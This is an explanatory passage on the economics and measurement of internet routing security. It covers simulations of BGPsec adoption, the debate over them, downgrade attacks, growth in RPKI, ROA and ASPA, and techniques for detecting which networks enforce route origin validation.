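The hypothetical networks above care only about security. In *Let the Market Drive Deployment* (2011), Gill, Schapira and Goldberg proposed a different reason to adopt, which was revenue. If some networks prefer secure routes, traffic will move towards the providers that can offer them, so a provider that bills by traffic will want to offer them. BGPsec was not yet a standard, so they studied two older designs for securing paths, S-BGP and soBGP, which their model treats alike.

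Their plan asks little of each network:

- Adopters still choose routes by price and then by length, and use security only to break ties.
- *Stubs*, the 85 percent of networks that have no customers of their own, run a light version. They sign the announcements for their own prefixes but do not check anyone else's, which could take a software update instead of a new router.
- Governments or industry groups persuade a few well-connected networks to go first.

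A path counts as secure only if every network on it has adopted. Adopters don't prefer a partly secured path, because attackers could exploit such a preference to draw in networks that would otherwise choose the true route.

#### The model

Gill and her co-authors simulated this plan on a map of about 36,000 networks from December 2010. About 6,000 are internet providers that carry other networks' traffic. Five are content companies (Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Akamai and Limelight), which together originate 10 percent of all traffic in the main case. The rest are stubs. In the simulation, every network spreads its traffic evenly over all destinations.

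A provider's utility, *u*, stands for the traffic it earns money from. For each destination, the model adds up the traffic of all the networks whose route runs through the provider. It then counts one of two things:

- *Outgoing utility* counts traffic that the provider hands on to a customer.
- *Incoming utility* counts traffic that the provider receives from a customer.

Real providers earn from both, but Gill and colleagues ran the two versions separately to keep the model simple.

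The simulation proceeds in rounds. At the start only the early adopters and their stub customers are secure. In each round, every provider works out the utility *u′* that it would have if it changed its own choice and nobody else did. It changes if

*u′* > (1 + θ) × *u*

The threshold θ (theta) is the cost of adoption. At θ = 5 percent, a provider adopts only if it expects its paying traffic to grow by more than 5 percent. Game theorists call this rule *myopic best response*, because each player picks the best reply to the present situation without looking further ahead. A provider that adopts also installs the light version at all its stub customers. The process ends when no provider wants to change.

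In one contest in the simulation, two providers, AS 8359 and AS 13789, competed for traffic to the same stub. The carrier Sprint, an early adopter, had an equally good route to the stub through each, and its ordinary tie-break favoured AS 8359. AS 13789 could take Sprint's traffic by adopting, and it did so in the first round. By the fourth round AS 8359 had lost about 3 percent of its original utility to competitors that had adopted, so it adopted as well. Its utility jumped to more than 125 percent of the starting level, then fell back as other providers adopted. The map contained more than 6,500 such contests around the early adopters.

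#### Ten early adopters

In the main case, the early adopters are the five content companies and five of the largest carriers, and θ is 5 percent. In the first round, 548 providers adopted, which made more than 5,000 networks secure, including their stubs. Hundreds more providers adopted in each of the next rounds. By the end, 85 percent of networks and 80 percent of providers had adopted, and 65 percent of all paths were secure, fairly close to the 72 percent that the square rule would give.

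Only 8 percent of providers finished more than 5 percent above their starting utility, because they were competing for a fixed amount of traffic and security no longer set anyone apart once nearly everyone had it. But refusing to adopt was usually worse, as the holdouts finished 13 percent below their starting utility on average. The remaining fifth of providers never adopted because they faced no competition for their customers' traffic.

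Gill and colleagues calculate that adoption can progress even if security affects only 3.5 percent of routing decisions. The share is small because most networks have a single best route to most destinations, and so no tie to break.

#### High costs and hard choices

When θ is below 5 percent, almost any set of early adopters is enough. From about 10 percent, the choice matters, and the five best-connected carriers lead to more adoption than 200 networks picked at random. The five content companies alone lead to hardly more adoption than having no early adopters, because even the traffic they originate is small compared with what the largest carriers transport.

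At θ = 50 percent, it takes the 200 best-connected providers to bring in 53 percent of networks. Of the networks that adopted, 96 percent were stubs whose providers had installed the light version for them, and only 4 percent had responded to competition. By the square rule, at most about 28 percent of paths would be secure. When adoption is expensive, the cascade mostly disappears, and most adoption comes from large providers upgrading their customers.

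A government would also find it hard to compute the best set of early adopters. Gill and colleagues prove that finding the set of a given size that leads to the most adoption is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Even getting within a constant factor of the best answer is NP-hard. Good approximations exist in standard models of how a technology spreads among friends because each person looks only at immediate neighbours, but here a provider's choice depends on whole paths, including distant networks. A sensible guess, such as starting with the largest carriers, could still work well.

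#### Reasons to switch security off

A provider that has adopted never wants to reverse its decision if only outgoing traffic counts, but it sometimes does if incoming traffic counts. Gill and colleagues found an example in the Indian provider AS 4755. In one state of the model, Akamai sent traffic for 24 of AS 4755's stub customers along a secure route through NTT, which is AS 4755's own provider, so AS 4755 earned nothing for receiving it. If AS 4755 switched security off, Akamai would break the tie in favour of a route through one of AS 4755's customers, and AS 4755 would be paid for receiving the same traffic.

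The gain over the whole network was only 0.5 percent, below the 5 percent threshold of the main case, and Gill and colleagues expect such cases to be rare. Providers that would profit from switching security off for particular destinations are easier to find, and at least 10 percent of providers could be in that position. In principle, a group of providers could keep switching security on and off forever, and deciding whether a given network will settle down is NP-hard.

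### Bush's objections and the reply

Randy Bush, a veteran network engineer, attacked the paper on the NANOG mailing list within weeks of its presentation. In *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, Bush (2011) called its economics naive to the point of being misleading. The title borrows a phrase George H. W. Bush used against Ronald Reagan's economic plans, as the Internet Governance Project's *Do not complicate routing security with voodoo economics* (2011) explained. Randy Bush told the list that he was provoked by the paper's connection with a working group advising the US communications regulator, which meant that the ideas might end up in rules for operators.

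His main objection was that carrying more traffic between providers often costs more than it brings in. In the rare cases where providers had manipulated routes in this way, he wrote, they had usually tried to get rid of traffic, whereas the model assumes they want to attract it. He also thought that the paper neglected the growth of the content companies, and that networks would adopt routing security for the sake of security or not at all. He saw the largest obstacle as the power RPKI would give the regional registries over operators' routes.

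Goldberg (2011), replying with Schapira under the same title, defended the link between traffic and income. Providers usually bill customers according to their traffic near the busiest times, so more traffic generally means a larger bill. They conceded that some providers lose money carrying traffic and earn it elsewhere, but argued that the plan needs only most providers to earn some revenue from carrying traffic. They read the steep fall in prices as a sign of fierce competition for customers. Other motives, including security itself, would add to the effect. They had also run the simulation with the content companies originating up to half of all traffic, and with thousands of extra links between those companies and other networks.

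The two sides also disagreed about whether networks prefer routes through customers to routes through peers, as the model assumes. Bush wrote that several of the largest carriers had done the reverse for decades. An operator who signed his message "patrick" had checked well over half of the networks that buy transit from no one, and found that they preferred customer routes. He had checked only a small number of customers, however. Another operator, who had worked for more than one such network, said the same of all of them. Bush repeated that some of the world's largest providers differed. Goldberg and Schapira answered that operators keep their policies private and that nobody had a better general model.

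Bush seems to have been mostly wrong about that assumption, at least for the typical large carrier. His point about costs is more serious, and the reply does not fully answer it. Falling prices show that providers compete, but they also reduce the profit on each extra unit of traffic, and a provider that makes no profit on extra traffic has no reason to seek it. Neither side gave figures for providers' margins. The reply also did not address his point about the registries. Still, Goldberg and Schapira had never offered a forecast, and they wrote in their paper that the model cannot predict adoption in practice.

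### Security that an attacker can bypass

Gill and colleagues counted secure paths, but networks may stop using a secure path during an attack. *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013) measured how much protection path security would add if only some networks adopted it. The study assumed that ROAs and enforcement were already in place everywhere, so plain hijacks would fail.

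The attacker in their model forges a path by claiming to be the victim's direct neighbour, and announces it over ordinary, unsigned BGP. For each pair of attacker and victim, they calculated the share of other networks that still chose a true route to the victim, then averaged over the pairs. With no path security, the average was at least 60 percent. The forged path is one step longer than a real origin's announcement, and many networks prefer the real route for that reason alone.

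Any further gain depends on how networks rank security against cost and route length. In a survey of 100 operators, 10 percent said they would put security first, 20 percent would put it below cost but above length, and 41 percent would use it only to break ties. The others did not answer. Networks have good reason to be cautious about putting security first, since a secure route may run through an expensive provider while an unsigned one runs through a paying customer.

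This caution permits a *downgrade attack*, in which a network that has a secure route abandons it for a false one. For example, the web-hosting company AS 21740 normally reaches the carrier Level 3 over a secure route through a provider. An attacker falsely claims a link to Level 3, and the false route reaches AS 21740 through a peer. AS 21740 cannot reject the route for being unsigned, because most of the internet is unsigned. It therefore switches to the false route, which is cheaper, and sends its data to the attacker, even though the signatures on the secure route are still valid.

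Some networks will choose the false route whoever adopts, because it is cheaper or shorter than anything the victim can offer. Lychev and colleagues call these networks doomed. By counting them, they could put a ceiling on the protection available from *any* set of adopters:

| How networks rank a secure route | Operators who favoured this | Highest possible share choosing a true route | Most that path security can add to the 60 percent |
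|---|---|---|---|
| Above cost and length | 10% | about 100% | about 40 points |
| Below cost, above length | 20% | 89% | 29 points |
| As a tie-breaker only | 41% | 75% | 15 points |

Realistic adoption falls well short of these ceilings. Lychev and colleagues simulated adoption by half of all networks, including the 13 largest carriers, the next 100 and all their stubs. If every adopter put security above cost, the average share rose by about 24 points. Another version added 17 content companies and measured only attacks on them. There the gain was at least 26 points if adopters put security first, at least 9.4 if they ranked it below cost, and at least 4 if they used it as a tie-breaker.

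Adoption by the 13 largest carriers and their stubs, about a fifth of all networks, added less than 0.2 points for the adopters unless networks put security first when choosing routes. Most networks reach those carriers by paying a provider, so they prefer almost any false route that arrives through a peer or a customer. Lychev and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the next tier of carriers, although adoption by the 13 largest of those and their stubs added only about 1 point.

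This undercuts the earlier plan, which two of the same researchers helped write. To make BGPsec easy to adopt, that plan used security only as a tie-breaker and started with several of the largest carriers. In the later simulations, both choices were among the least useful for stopping attacks. The light version for stubs made little difference to the results, so the findings don't undercut that part of the plan.

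Partial adoption can even harm networks that have not adopted. In one simulated case, the provider of a small Polish network adopted path security and switched from a short unsigned route to a longer secure one. The Polish network had not adopted and still chose routes by length. The true route through its provider was now longer than the attacker's false one, so it chose the false one. This harm cannot occur when networks use security only as a tie-breaker, and in the simulations it was less common than the reverse, in which a network gains protection because its provider has adopted.

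These figures count networks rather than traffic, and the survey asked operators how they expected to use a protocol that none of them ran. But the ranking of the three policies barely changed when Lychev and colleagues added more than 550,000 possible links to their map. The mechanism also does not depend on exact numbers, because an attacker can offer a cheap unsigned route as long as networks must accept unsigned routes and prefer cheap ones.

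### BGPsec since 2017

BGPsec adoption has been about as poor as the more pessimistic models would suggest. APNIC's *BGPsec* (2025), by researchers at SIDN Labs in the Netherlands, reports that no network was using the standard in production eight years after the IETF published it. The researchers knew of no hardware router that supported it. None of the repositories run by the five regional registries could yet publish the certificates that BGPsec routers need, although operators could set up their own repositories.

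The researchers tested the five software routers they could find, all offshoots of other projects and two to ten years old. All five could produce correct signatures, though the researchers had to patch one first. The routers were worse at checking signatures. One accepted a signature made with any registered key, even if the key belonged to a different network, and crashed when it received a BGPsec message from one of the others. The researchers judged the software good enough for experiments but far from ready for production.

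This fits the tipping-point example, in which adoption stays at zero unless someone pushes it past the threshold. It does not refute the cascade that Gill and colleagues model, because no early adopters started one. At most, the record is evidence that θ was very high. A network that cannot buy a suitable router faces a cost far above 5 percent of its transit income.

The models also leave out the companies that make the routers and the registries that issue the certificates, and these may have been waiting too. Manufacturers have little reason to build a feature before network operators request it, and operators are unlikely to request it while no product offers it. Huston recalls in the APNIC essay that router makers at the IETF had resisted changes to BGP, which would cost them money and bring in no new revenue. A subsidy paid only to networks might therefore have failed, even if it had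 covered their costs in the model.

The registries have since given BGPsec low priority. AFRINIC's *Advancing RPKI NRO RPKI Program in 2025* lists the services that all five agreed to treat as core. These include ASPA, in which a network publishes a signed list of its providers. BGPsec is on a separate list of nice-to-have features. In May 2025 the European registry still planned to sign BGPsec certificates. In *RPKI Features 2025*, Bruijnzeels (2025) said one reason was to help developers improve the standards. He called signing the easy part and named performance and downgrade attacks among the remaining problems.

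Some researchers have responded by designing protocols that provide benefits earlier. *Secure Inter-domain Routing and Forwarding via Verifiable Forwarding Commitments* (2023) proposes FC-BGP, whose signatures remain useful even when some networks on the path have not adopted it. In the paper's simulations, FC-BGP protected 18 percent more paths than BGPsec when only the top 0.5 percent of networks took part.

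ASPA has the same advantage and is already in use. Bruijnzeels also notes that it lets routes through if the checking system breaks down, so an adopter runs less risk of cutting itself off. Early adopters still depend on others to some extent. In one of his examples, a network receives a forged route from its provider and can reject it only after both the victim and a large carrier at the top of the path have published lists.

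*RPKI's 2025 year in review* (APNIC, 2026) reports that 556 networks had a published ASPA list at the end of 2025, up from 87 a year earlier. A network that publishes a list may not use other networks' lists to reject routes. The European registry made publishing much easier that year, so convenience may explain as much of the growth as better incentives do.

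## How adoption grew, as measured

ROA coverage grew from about 4 percent of routes in 2014 to about two-thirds by the summer of 2026, while BGPsec went unused. Most of the largest carriers also began to reject Invalid routes. ASPA adoption is still at an early stage.

### The signing curve

The 2014 figure is Goldberg's, from three years after the registries opened RPKI for general use. Many of the later figures come from a monitor run by NIST, the US standards agency. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) reports that the monitor first showed ROAs for a majority of IPv4 routes on 1 May 2024. IPv6 routes had passed that mark in late 2023.

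APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) puts the IPv4 share at 60.3 percent in February 2026. Hurricane Electric, a large carrier, publishes its own count, which reached a record 67.43 percent for IPv4 and IPv6 together on 29 June, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026). Four weeks later, IPv4 alone stood at 65.58 percent.

| Date | Share with a ROA | Basis |
|---|---|---|
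| 2014 | about 4% | Routes, Goldberg |
| Early 2022 | about a third | Routes, Madory |
| 1 May 2024 | just over 50% | IPv4 routes, NIST monitor |
| February 2026 | 60.3% | IPv4 routes, NIST monitor |
| July 2026 | 65.6% | IPv4 routes, Hurricane Electric |

The last two rows are not exactly comparable. The 60.3 percent includes only Valid routes, while Hurricane Electric seems to count every route that has a ROA, even if the route contradicts it. These Invalid routes made up another 2.0 percent in February. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from China, whose carriers signed most of their routes between April and July, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*.

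IPinfo, a company that sells data about internet addresses, reports a higher figure. Its *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) found that the Valid share of prefixes rose from 54.0 percent in September 2025 to 70.3 percent a year later. But IPinfo's starting figure is lower than NIST's. The quarterly NIST figures that Gorman (2026) presented for the North American registry ARIN in *Routing Security Update* were all above 56 percent from spring 2025 onwards, so the 70.3 percent does not belong at the end of the table.

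The share of prefixes with a ROA can fall while their number grows. Between 29 June and 26 July 2026, the number of prefixes with a ROA grew by about 15,000, but the routing table grew by 29,000 prefixes, so the share reported by Hurricane Electric fell to 67.16 percent.

On these numbers, signing grew by less than 4 percentage points a year from 2014 to early 2022, by about 7 a year over the next two years, and by just under 6 a year from then until February 2026. Madory describes the NIST curve as remarkably steady over the four years before May 2024, so the faster pace probably began around 2020.

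### Routes, addresses, organisations and traffic

Published percentages often differ because they measure different things. Suppose a carrier announces its block of 65,536 addresses as 16 routes, and four small firms each announce one route for 256 addresses. One of the small firms runs a video service that receives 90 percent of the traffic to the five networks, and the carrier receives 5 percent.

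| Who signs | Routes | Addresses | Organisations | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the carrier | 80% | 98.5% | 20% | 5% |
| Only the video firm | 5% | 0.4% | 20% | 90% |

Adoption figures differ modestly depending on what is counted. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) found that in April 2025 ROAs covered 55.8 percent of IPv4 prefixes and 51.5 percent of the IPv4 addresses that networks announced. Of the organisations that hold addresses directly from a registry, 49.3 percent had published at least one ROA, and 44.9 percent had published ROAs for all the addresses they held.

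Barely half of IPv4 routes had a ROA in May 2024, but Madory calculated that 70.3 percent of traffic was going to Valid routes, because the big content companies and consumer internet providers had already signed ROAs. That figure comes from the traffic records of Kentik's customers, so it may not represent the whole internet. It also gives little weight to services that don't send much data but that everyone depends on, such as the lookup of website addresses.

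Counting organisations can give a misleading picture of how much address space is covered. Gorman reports that the share of government organisations in ARIN's region that had registered for RPKI rose from 7.6 to 20.0 percent in the year to early 2026, but the share of their address space with a ROA rose only from 4.9 to 6.9 percent. Among companies and other private holders, 21.4 percent had registered, but ROAs covered 48.1 percent of the addresses because the largest holders were more likely to create them. About 15 percent of the registered organisations had not created any ROAs.

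The number of ROAs is a poor measure of how many addresses they cover. APNIC's review of 2025 shows that the number of ROAs grew 23 percent that year, while the number of IPv4 addresses they covered grew only 10 percent.

IPinfo's count by address also helps separate the long trend from the jump in 2026. The share of IPv4 addresses in Valid routes was 42.7 percent in September 2023, 47.9 percent in 2024, 53.1 percent in 2025 and 65.0 percent in 2026. Outside China, the share grew at about its usual pace from 2025 to 2026, rising from 58.0 to 63.2 percent, slightly less than the gain of the year before.

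### Which carriers began to enforce

ROAs are public, so anyone can count them, but outsiders can't see a network's router settings. Chung (2026), who measures enforcement from outside, lists the sources observers used earlier: operators' blog and mailing-list posts, a spreadsheet that volunteers filled in, and a test page run by Cloudflare. The resulting record is best for large carriers, which tend to announce when they start enforcing.

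- **February 2019:** AT&T announces that it rejects Invalid routes from its peers.
- **April 2020:** Cloudflare starts its public tracker. ISPreview notes that Google, Zayo, Level 3, Vodafone and Comcast have yet to deploy RPKI fully.
- **2022:** All but two of the carriers that buy transit from no one reject Invalid routes. One of the two, Zayo, begins to reject them from its peers.
- **April 2024:** Zayo begins to reject them from its customers too, in stages, which leaves one carrier in that group.
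- **February 2026:** Sparkle, another global carrier, begins to reject Invalid routes. Donnini (2026), in *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating*, names Bell Canada and Deutsche Telekom among those that already did.

A network described as one that "enforces" the practice may still accept some invalid routes. Zayo began rejecting them from its peers in 2022 but took about two more years to reject them from its customers. According to Madory, the 2022 change made little difference because nearly all of Zayo's big peers were already discarding invalid routes before Zayo could receive them. The routes that still entered came from customers. Rejecting those is commercially harder, since a customer whose own records are wrong may lose its connection and complain.

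Cloudflare's *Is BGP Safe Yet?*, which announced the tracker, estimated that the networks enforcing by April 2020, together with their direct and indirect customers, made up around half of the internet. A few dozen decisions can therefore cover many networks. Adoption looks much lower when networks are counted individually. Ipregistry cites an analysis by Antonio Prado, which found that route origin validation fully protects 12.3 percent of networks and that 36.2 percent do not validate at all.

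The carriers at the top of the internet began enforcing before most routes were signed. By early 2022, nearly all of these transit-free carriers were rejecting Invalid routes, although two-thirds of routes still had no ROA.

### ASPA's first year

ASPA has kept growing quickly from 556 networks at the end of 2025. Hurricane Electric counted 2,229 networks with a published list on 26 July 2026, or 2.54 percent of the total. *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (Zhang, 2026) reports 4,136 by 16 November, which is nearly 5 percent if the total has hardly changed since July. ROAs took about three years to reach 4 percent, but that is a share of routes rather than networks, so the comparison is loose.

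The growth followed the arrival of tools. In a February talk, Bruijnzeels (2026) compared the number of lists with the release dates of the publishing tools. Until July 2025, a network had to run its own RPKI software, Krill, and type commands. Krill then gained a graphical interface. The European registry, RIPE NCC, added ASPA to its web dashboard on 26 November, and ARIN followed in January 2026. In *Six Months of ASPA*, Bruijnzeels (2026) reports that networks in the European region created more than 1,000 lists within about six months of RIPE NCC's change. By July, three of the five registries offered the service, and APNIC (2026) expected the other two to follow by the end of the year.

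These counts give every list equal weight, although some protect far more routes than others. Zhang examined 70 networks that used their lists to declare that they have no provider. Fifty-three of them appeared in none of the routes in the public archives, so their lists currently have no effect. Seven others, all belonging to large carriers such as Cogent and Arelion, each appeared in routes to about 80 percent of all prefixes. A list from one of these seven serves the same purpose as North's record in the clinic example.

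Zhang also ranked networks by how many ASPA publishers name them as a provider. Only six of the top 15 had published a list of their own. Hurricane Electric, which counts other networks' lists, had not published one, though 621 publishers name it as a provider. Other networks can therefore check the step from one of those publishers to Hurricane Electric, but not the next step up. APNIC adds that networks have been slower to use the lists for validation than to create them.

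### Where organisations stop on the way to signing

Gouda and colleagues wanted to know why about half of address holders had still not signed. They used two models from the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose theory of diffusion describes how new practices spread through a group.

Rogers's model sorts adopters by how early they act. The first 2.5 percent are innovators, the next 13.5 percent early adopters, the next 34 percent the early majority, another 34 percent the late majority, and the last 16 percent laggards. Rogers's "early adopters" are a fixed share of the population, unlike the hand-picked first movers in the BGPsec simulations. With 49.3 percent of organisations holding at least one ROA, signing had almost reached the end of the early majority. The late majority would sign next, and in Rogers's account this group adopts a practice only once it is widespread.

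The label explains little by itself because the boundaries are fixed percentages, so any practice at 49 percent adoption would get the same label. It is also based on the assumption that everyone will eventually adopt.

Rogers's other model is more useful here. It divides a single organisation's decision into five stages, and Gouda and colleagues looked for evidence of each stage in public data.

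| Stage | What the address holder does | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Learns about RPKI | Whether it had a ROA in the past year |
| Persuasion | Forms an opinion of it | Almost nothing |
| Decision | Chooses whether to sign and plans its ROAs | How complicated its address blocks are |
| Implementation | Gains access to the registry's system and publishes | Differences between registries |
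| Confirmation | Keeps its ROAs in place | ROAs that later disappear |

The measure for knowledge is weak because it does not distinguish a university that has studied RPKI and decided against it from one that has never heard of it. Gouda and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation can be aware without signing, but they still attribute much of the gap between sectors to a lack of awareness. Internet providers had ROAs for 79 percent of their IPv4 prefixes and hosting companies for 74 percent, compared with 27 percent for academic networks and 21 percent for governments. Lack of awareness may well be part of the reason, but so may a lack of staff, or the fact that routing is not a university's main business.

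There is better evidence that planning slows adoption. If a carrier signs a large block in its own name, every smaller prefix inside it that a customer announces under the customer's own network number becomes Invalid, unless that prefix already has a ROA. The safe order is to sign the smallest prefixes first, which means finding the customers and getting them to respond. In April 2025, some of the largest carriers still had ROAs for less than 20 percent of their address space. They had passed many of their addresses on to customers, and operators told Gouda and colleagues that coordinating with those customers slowed them down. Some contracts require the customer to request the ROA. A shortage of engineers can hardly explain the delay at companies of that size.

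Adoption can also fall. Gouda and colleagues show five networks that had signed much or all of their address space, in some cases for years, before their coverage dropped to almost nothing. The researchers could not establish why. The owners may have withdrawn the ROAs on purpose or forgotten to renew them.

#### How much would be easy to sign

Gouda and colleagues call an unsigned prefix *RPKI-ready* if its holder has activated RPKI at the registry and has not reassigned the prefix to a customer, and if no network announces a smaller prefix inside it. They found that 47.4 percent of unsigned IPv4 prefixes and 71.2 percent of unsigned IPv6 prefixes were RPKI-ready. Many of these, amounting to 20.1 percent of all unsigned prefixes in IPv4 and 41.5 percent in IPv6, belonged to organisations that had published another ROA within the past year and so knew how to do it.

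A few organisations also held many of the easy cases. Seventy-six organisations held 40 percent of the RPKI-ready IPv4 prefixes, while about 28,000 organisations with one prefix each together held 5.2 percent. A campaign aimed at small networks would therefore reach many organisations but barely raise the global share.

According to the abstract of *ru-RPKI-ready*, action by ten organisations could increase coverage by 7 percent in IPv4 and 19 percent in IPv6. These are relative increases. The share of IPv4 prefixes covered would rise by 3.9 percentage points, from 57.3 to 61.2 percent, and the share of IPv6 prefixes by 11.9 points, from 63.4 to 75.3 percent. (The starting values are a little higher than the coverage the paper gives elsewhere for the same month.) The IPv4 and IPv6 lists of ten organisations overlap only partly. Seven of the IPv4 organisations, including China Mobile, Korea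 Telecom and the American carrier CenturyLink, had issued ROAs before, so ignorance of RPKI could not have held them back.

Events in 2026 support the idea that a few holders can raise the total. Five of the ten IPv4 organisations are in China, Mexico and Egypt. IPinfo found that the share of addresses in Valid routes rose within a year from 37 to 78 percent in Mexico and from 23 to 99 percent in Egypt, and by even more in China.

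The remaining unsigned prefixes will be harder to sign. The holders of 27.2 percent of unsigned IPv4 prefixes had not activated RPKI. The US Department of Defense and other federal bodies hold many of the largest of these blocks and had not signed the agreement ARIN requires.

### Why signing sped up around 2020

The share of announced address space with a ROA grew 2.5- to 3-fold in the six years to 2025, according to Gouda and colleagues. Operators and researchers usually attribute this growth to easier registry tools, changed legal terms, demands from cloud providers, and enforcement by large carriers. All four fit the period at least roughly, but the evidence is uneven.

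Easier tools have the broadest support as an explanation for the growth in adoption. Most signers rely on the registries' hosted systems, which handle the cryptography for them. These systems account for more than 90 percent of all ROA entries worldwide, and 98 percent of the organisations using RPKI at ARIN use them. If a registry's system is awkward to use, few organisations have a practical alternative.

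Gouda and colleagues also compared ROA coverage by region. In April 2025, ROAs covered almost 80 percent of announced IPv4 space in the region of RIPE NCC, which has invested in user-friendly tools. Coverage was almost 35 percent in the region of AFRINIC, the African registry, which makes members obtain a separate certificate before they can use RPKI.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the tools, because RIPE NCC also trains operators and AFRINIC has been in a legal and financial crisis since 2021. Hermoso's *Asia Pacific RPKI Update* shows that Africa's share of Valid IPv4 routes rose about 18 percentage points in the year to February 2026, more than any other region's. The rise of ASPA after each new tool is better evidence of the tools' effect, because the registries introduced them at different times. But ARIN's region had only about 200 ASPA lists by April 2026, three months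 after its tool opened, so convenience is not enough on its own.

ARIN requires networks that download its RPKI records to accept a long agreement, with a clause meant to protect ARIN if someone sues over the data, and some operators refuse. In April 2020, Mark Tinka told other operators that his network did not load ARIN's records, which made it fail Cloudflare's test (Tinka 2020, *"Is BGP safe yet?" test*).

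Madory could see the likely effect in the routing table. Job Snijders, an engineer at Fastly, deliberately announces two Invalid routes. One contradicts a ROA published through ARIN, and the other contradicts a ROA published through RIPE NCC. The route with the ARIN record spread slightly further, which suggests that some networks reject Invalid routes but never see ARIN's records. Two routes are a small sample, but the same network announces both, so the difference isn't due to the announcing network.

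This is evidence that legal terms can hold back enforcement, but it does not show that better terms caused the acceleration. Gouda and colleagues give much credit to ARIN's changed rules for old address blocks, but the announcement they cite dates from 2024, after new RPKI registrations at ARIN had jumped from 891 in 2022 to 1,453 in 2023. The change may have helped later, since the share of IPv4 routes that were Valid rose by about 10 percentage points in ARIN's region in the year to February 2026, against about 6 worldwide. Signing a contract does not remove every obstacle, as 16.6 percent of unsigned prefixes belonged to organisations that had signed ARIN's agreement but not activated RPKI.

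The **cloud providers** Amazon and Google require a ROA from customers who want to use their own addresses in the cloud. Gorman names such requirements as one reason yearly registrations at ARIN rose from 727 in 2021 to 1,839 in 2025. ARIN's opinion deserves some weight because it deals with these organisations directly. But Gorman also credits training and persuasion by other operators, and does not estimate how much each contributed.

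Enforcement by large carriers is the explanation that best fits the theory, since signing is useful only if others enforce. Several of the largest carriers began to enforce between 2019 and 2022, as signing sped up. But the growth in signing could also have led carriers to enforce, because enforcing is more useful when more networks sign.

Enforcement also gives address holders a reason to hesitate. In January 2024 an intruder logged in to Orange España's account at RIPE NCC with the password "ripeadmin" and changed its RPKI records, which made many of its genuine routes Invalid. Other networks rejected those routes, and at least one fell below 20 percent of its normal reach.

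Dates alone cannot show which effect was stronger. Better tests would be to check whether networks signed sooner after their own provider began enforcing, or to ask the people who signed why they did. Gouda and colleagues held long discussions with six routing experts, but those were about how to plan a ROA.

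## Tests of whether networks enforce and whether naming them works

Before researchers can study what makes networks enforce, they have to find out which ones do. Outsiders can see only the effects of a network's settings, and those can mislead. Suppose a researcher finds that the school in the clinic example has no route to a hijacked prefix. The school may have rejected the false route, or South may have rejected it first and never passed it on, which would look the same from outside. The school may also have ignored the route because of its price or length.

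### Changing one record at a time

Gilad and colleagues tried to infer enforcement from public routes. They looked for origins that announced both Valid and Invalid routes, then for networks that appeared on the path of the Valid route but not the Invalid one. On this evidence, they counted 9 of the 100 largest networks as enforcing.

Reuter, Bush and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Rigorous Methodology for Measuring Adoption of RPKI Route Validation*, repeated the analysis with data from 960 routers instead of 44. They found four enforcing networks, none of them among the 100 largest. They then drew 5,000 random samples of 44 routers. In 82 percent of the samples, at least half of the networks that seemed to enforce carried Invalid routes in the full data.

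Much of the confusion came from ordinary traffic management. A company with two providers may announce its whole block through one and part of it through the other, to steer incoming traffic. If its ROA allows only the whole block, the route for that part is Invalid. The two routes then follow different paths even though nobody has filtered anything.

Reuter and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with their own prefixes, using PEERING, a research network that can announce prefixes to hundreds of other networks.

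1. They announced two similar /24s in the same way, one as a reference and one for the experiment. ROAs made both Valid.
2. They kept only the networks that used the same route to both.
3. They changed the ROA for the experimental prefix to name a different origin. The announcement stayed the same but was now Invalid.
4. They left each setting in place for eight hours, checked which networks had changed their route to the experimental prefix alone, and switched back and forth to confirm the result.

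Anything else that disturbed the routes should have affected the reference prefix too, so a change in only one prefix pointed to the ROA. To identify which network had reacted, the researchers needed networks connected directly to PEERING. Of 730 such networks, only 68 had direct routes visible in public data.

Reuter and colleagues found three enforcing networks in 2017, including one without a direct connection, and all three operators confirmed the finding. One network no longer showed up as enforcing in August, and its operator said it had switched enforcement off in July. Another rejected Invalid routes only if they came through a shared server at the Amsterdam exchange, so a network correctly identified as enforcing may do so on only some of its connections.

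### Measuring thousands of networks

*RoVista* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reached far more networks by using Invalid routes that others were already announcing. It also used some older computers that take the identification number for each IPv4 packet from a single counter, which rises by one with every packet they send. Anyone who can get replies from such a machine can tell how many packets it sent to others between replies.

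The researchers sent a request to a server behind an Invalid route and forged the source address, so that the request seemed to come from the machine. The server answered the machine, which had asked for nothing and sent back a rejection. The counter then showed one of three patterns:

- **One jump:** the rejection reached the server, so nobody on the way filtered the route.
- **Two jumps, a few seconds apart:** the rejection did not arrive, so the server tried again. The machine's network, or one upstream, was probably filtering.
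- **No jump:** the server's answer never reached the machine, so the test could not settle the question.

Over 20 months they measured more than 28,000 networks. Of these, 12.3 percent had full protection and 36.2 percent had none. The analysis that Ipregistry cited in 2026 has the same two percentages, so it probably relies on this older data.

RoVista cannot distinguish a network that enforces from one that doesn't but whose provider does. The method also works less well as enforcement spreads, because fewer Invalid prefixes are usable. Li, Xu and Chung (2026) report in *RScope (or RoVista+)* that the number has fallen from 40 or 50 to about five.

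Li, Xu and colleagues' new system, described in *RScope* (2026), goes back to controlled announcements. They run the repository from which other networks' RPKI software downloads the ROA for a test prefix, so they can give one copy of the software a ROA that makes the route Invalid and every other copy one that makes it Valid. If a network then loses contact with the prefix, it probably uses that copy and enforces.

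Timing helps distinguish networks that enforce from those that depend on a provider. Networks that do their own enforcement update their routers at different times, while a provider's customers lose a test route together. In one test, 94 networks behind Comcast lost the route simultaneously.

Of the 21,827 networks measured since May 2025, 2,942 (13.5 percent) had protection, but only 1,127 (5.2 percent) enforced for themselves. Li and colleagues also report that about 74 percent of the 5,000 largest networks enforce for themselves. That would be some 3,700 networks, more than three times the 1,127 they found in total, so the percentage must refer to a smaller group. *Exploring the Landscape of RPKI Relying Parties* (Mirdita, Schulmann and Waidner, 2025) cites enforcement of at least 27 percent worldwide. Such percentages are hard to compare without knowing whether they count the networks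 that reject routes or all the networks that benefit.

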